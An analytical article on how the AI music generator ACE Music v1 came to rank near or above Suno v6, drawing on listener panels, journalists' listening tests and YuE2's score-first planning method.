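Even the same scorer, SongEval, has given conflicting results. Gong and colleagues reported that the open model ACE-Step 1.5 equalled or beat Suno v5 on every SongEval rating. But in WildSongBench, ACE-Step 1.5 averaged 3.85 on SongEval and Suno v5 averaged 4.36. Differences in prompts, settings and the choice of takes could all have contributed.

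AudioBox, a scorer with the narrower task of estimating production quality, including clarity and fidelity, did better. It put YuE2 above every commercial system in the test. The trained listeners also preferred YuE2's audio quality to that of each of the six systems in the table, although the difference from Suno v6 could be due to chance. They still preferred Suno v6's songs overall. Software may therefore measure a real property of the sound without predicting which song people will choose.

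### What trained listeners preferred

The YuE2 panel is a useful second opinion on Suno v6 because it followed stricter published rules than the vocal board. Its 62 paid members had conservatory training or a background in audio AI research. They had to hear at least 30 seconds of each song, three times the minimum at Artificial Analysis, and could vote for a tie or say they could not judge.

The developers hid five checks in every batch of 32 questions. Some checks played the same recording twice, and the only correct answer was a tie. Others repeated an earlier pair in the opposite order, and the listener had to choose the same song again. Anyone who got fewer than four of the five right failed the batch. The repeated pairs work as a check even when two songs are equally good, so they suit close comparisons.

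The panel favoured Suno v6 over YuE2's eight-take songs in 59.3% of judgements and favoured YuE2 in 31.6%. YuE2 did about as well as Suno v5, with 40.4% of judgements to Suno's 39.9%, and beat Suno v4.5 by 57.3% to 30.5%.

The panel also rated qualities separately. With ties split, Suno v6's share against YuE2's eight-take songs was 65% for musicality, 62% for accompaniment, 58% for vocals and 51% for audio quality. So its advantage over YuE2 came more from the music than from a cleaner recording, and was smaller in singing than in composition. A rival with unusually good voices might catch up on vocals, but the panel heard no songs from ACE Music v1.

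The results agree well with the vocal board where the two overlap. Mureka 9 is probably the board's Mureka V9, which was 81 points behind Suno v6 on 3 November. Converting the panel's shares to the same scale and averaging over the two YuE2 settings gives a gap of 76 points, with a margin of error of about 60 points either way. Because the panel used different listeners, lyrics and prompts, this agreement makes it less likely that Suno v6 ranks high because of a peculiarity of Artificial Analysis's evaluators.

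The vocal board did not include v6-wild, but by the same conversion v6-wild was about 80 points weaker than plain v6, so it probably would not have been a stronger opponent for ACE.

Trained listeners may still want different things than the general public does. According to a conference presentation of *Music Arena*, controlled listening tests differ from the way people enjoy music in real life. This caveat applies to both the YuE2 panel and Artificial Analysis.

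### Journalists' own tests

In three blind comparisons by 量子位, the reporter preferred ACE mainly for its voices. The reporter praised the clear female voice, pronunciation and breathing in ACE's K-pop song, but said Suno's voices seemed to float, as if covered by a layer of electronic sound.

These impressions fit the idea that ACE's strength is singing. But if the two models were equally good, a listener would choose ACE in all three pairs one time in eight. The article also does not say who picked the prompts, whether each song was the first take, or whether the reporter knew which model was which while listening. A company could get this result by supplying its favourite examples.

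The reporter then tried ACE Music alone, with requests that included a samba, a Japanese anime theme, a piece for African instruments, psychedelic space rock and a choral work. The last request was for a Mandarin rap with dense lyrics, which the reporter found clearly pronounced. The reporter attributed the weaker singing in Chinese overall to problems common to the whole industry. Good recordings of singing are scarce, and it is hard to align words with a voice. Chinese is harder still because the pitch of a syllable can change its meaning, while the melody also sets the pitch.

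The reporter made no Suno songs from these prompts, so the test can't show whether ACE is worse than Suno at Chinese. It does give Mandarin-speaking users a reason to try both.

硅星人 also published a listening test. The writer praised a string piece because the instruments kept to distinct parts and left room for the melody. That piece was made with ACE Studio, the workstation for musicians, so it is not evidence about ACE Music v1.

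### From prompt to score to audio

量子位 and DoNews both attribute much of ACE's success to symbolic planning. ACE Music writes an editable score first and then generates the recording from it. ACE calls this Symbolic CoT, after chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. 量子位 calls the method ACE's own invention, but *YuE2* mentions an earlier closed system, Seed-Music, that also went from a score to a finished song.

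ACE has not published how v1 carries out these steps. The nearest public design is YuE2. Ruibin Yuan, ACE's chief scientist, led its development, and ACE Studio is one of the institutions named on the paper. No published source identifies ACE Music v1 as YuE2, and the results suggest that the two differ. On the vocal board's scale, the trained listeners put YuE2 roughly 70 to 100 points behind Suno v6, while ACE Music v1 finished 16 points ahead of Suno v6.

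YuE2 makes a song in five steps:

1. The model receives a description of the style and the lyrics.
2. It writes a score in ABC, a notation that represents music as ordinary text. The score gives the tempo, metre and key, marks verses and choruses, and sets out the chords and the melodies for voice and instruments.
3. It writes a sequence of codes, 25 for each second of music, choosing each from 32,768 possibilities. These carry details that are awkward to write in a score.
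4. It starts from random noise and turns it into a compressed recording. At this stage the model can use the whole score and all the codes, including those for later parts of the song.
5. A decoder expands the result into stereo audio.

For a three-minute song, the third step produces 4,500 codes. The paper writes the process as a product of two probabilities, where y is the user's text, s the score, c the codes and z the compressed recording:

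p(s, c, z | y) = p(s, c | y) × p(z | y, s, c)

The first factor covers generating the score and codes from the text, and the second covers generating the recording from the text, score and codes. The model therefore fixes the melody and chords before it generates their sound.

Ordinary recordings come without matching scores, so the developers first built a program called SheetSage2 to transcribe them. They then trained YuE2 on about 346,000 hours of music, mostly synthetic or free of copyright restrictions. They left out the score in part of the training, which taught the same model to make songs without one.

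The musical scores could explain better songs only if the model followed them, and the recordings show that it did. The developers compared each score with a transcription of the song made from it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The result was 0.95 for melody and 0.92 for chords. When they compared the same scores with another song made from the same prompt, the figures fell to 0.22 for melody and 0.25 for chords.

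Planning also makes editing easier, a benefit the blind votes do not measure. When the developers changed some notes in a score and generated the song again, the new version matched 84% of the changed pitches and kept about 93% of the rest of the melody. 量子位 described a similar use, in which the chatbot Claude studied eight Chinese pop songs and wrote an 88-bar score for a medley, which ACE Music turned into a five-minute track.

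### The same model with and without planning

YuE2's developers tested planning by switching it off. They used the same trained model, 192 prompts and lyrics, and again kept whichever of two takes had the more accurate lyrics. The trained listeners compared the songs blind, in random order, hearing at least 30 seconds of each. Of 211 judgements, 104 (49.3%) favoured the planned song, 73 (34.6%) favoured the unplanned one and 34 (16.1%) were ties.

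If planning made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.7% of the time. That calculation accounts for repeated judgements by the same people and of the same songs.

One pair of songs shows how planning may help. In the planned song, the verse uses a pattern of two low notes and two high ones, and the chorus repeats it an octave higher with longer endings, so a listener can hear that the two sections belong together. The unplanned song repeats the same four notes through its verse, and its chorus is less closely related to them. This example was hand-picked, but in a separate comparison of 100 pairs, listeners also preferred the planned melodies, by 44.0% to 29.5%, and the planned chords, by 39.0% to 21.0%.

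With ties counted as half, planning won 57.3% of the preferences (range 52.1% to 62.6%). On the vocal board's scale, this is a gain of about 51 points (range 15 to 90). If planning helped ACE Music v1 by the same amount, the model would have scored around 1109 without it, between Suno v6-mini and Mureka V9.5. Even the low end of the range, 15 points, is about as large as ACE's lead over Suno v6.

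There are good reasons to treat that estimate as rough:

- ACE Music v1 is a different model, and a company could get more or less out of planning than YuE2's developers did.
- Planning the melody alone won only 53.7% of the preferences, which could be chance. The clear result came from planning melody and chords together.
- For vocals, planning won 55.0%, with a range of 49.1% to 60.9%. If ACE's advantage lies in its voices, planning may not be the reason.
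- Other design choices matter as much. Listeners gave 58.9% of the preferences to YuE2's single network over a version that split the work between two networks, a slightly larger effect than that of planning.

Following a musical score can also make a song worse. When the developers had YuE2 cover existing songs in new styles, the covers got higher musicality ratings on SongBench if the model ignored the original score, possibly because a melody and chords written for one style can suit another badly. A model that writes its own score first avoids this problem as long as the score fits the request, but a poor score could presumably spoil the recording.

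Suno may use some kind of planning too. Without knowing how v6 works, one can't assume that planning is a difference between the two models. YuE2 shows that planning is not enough to beat Suno v6.

### Other explanations

Each of the main explanations would lead to a different result in a suitable experiment:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Symbolic planning | ACE loses votes when it generates songs without a score |
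| Experience with singing | ACE does better against Suno v6 with vocals than without |
| Data from professionals | A version trained without those data loses votes |
| Better lyrics | ACE's lead shrinks when both models sing the same words |
| Chance | ACE's lead disappears with new songs and new votes |

ACE or Artificial Analysis could run most of these, but neither has published such a test.

**Experience with singing.** DoNews pointed out that ACE has long experience with synthetic singing and won in the ranking that suits it. ACE Studio now offers more than 160 artificial voices, according to 硅星人. The 量子位 reporter's impressions of the K-pop songs fit this explanation.

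A singing synthesiser gets its notes and words from the user, while a generator that plans its melody creates those inputs itself. ACE's earlier knowledge of singing synthesis could therefore be especially useful in a system that writes a score first, and the two explanations may be parts of a single one. This is plausible, but it is a guess because the model's design is secret.

**Data from professional musicians.** Finished songs give a model no examples of the versions that producers rejected. With users' permission, ACE Studio records the changes they make while working on a song. The company told 量子位 that it had collected more than three million records of these changes by September 2026.

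Developers could use such records to train a model to favour the choices that people made. If a producer replaces one chord with another, the two versions form a pair in which an expert has marked the better one, much like a vote on the vocal board. The edits also concern notes, chords and pronunciation, which a model with a written score can learn to adjust one at a time.

However, the number comes from ACE, and the company has not shown how it used the records or how much they helped. A musician can make hundreds of small edits to one song, so three million records may represent far fewer songs. Professionals may also have different tastes from the evaluators who vote.

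Suno also has access to people's choices. It gives users two songs per request, and its much larger audience can keep or discard them. Its team also holds weekly writing camps with artists, producers and songwriters, as Shulman wrote when v6 came out. ACE's records may be more detailed, but Suno is unlikely to lack feedback.

**Better lyrics.** Each model writes its own lyrics on the vocal board, so better lyrics could raise its ranking. The YuE2 panel provides indirect evidence on this. Every model there sang the lyrics supplied with the request, and Suno v6 still did best, so v6 does not need its own lyrics to win. There is no similar evidence for ACE.

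A difference in lyrics would probably affect only some votes, but the lead is small. If better lyrics had changed the winner in one of every 40 comparisons with Suno v6, they would account for the whole lead.

**Chance.** Luck could account for the order of the top two, but not for ACE's large leads over the models below Suno's.

Planning, singing experience and professional data may well explain how a newcomer reached Suno's level. It is less clear that they put ACE ahead of Suno v6, because that lead may not be real. Planning has the best evidence, since YuE2's developers changed only the planning and listeners noticed the difference. The evidence for the others is mainly the company's history, its own figures and one reporter's listening impressions.
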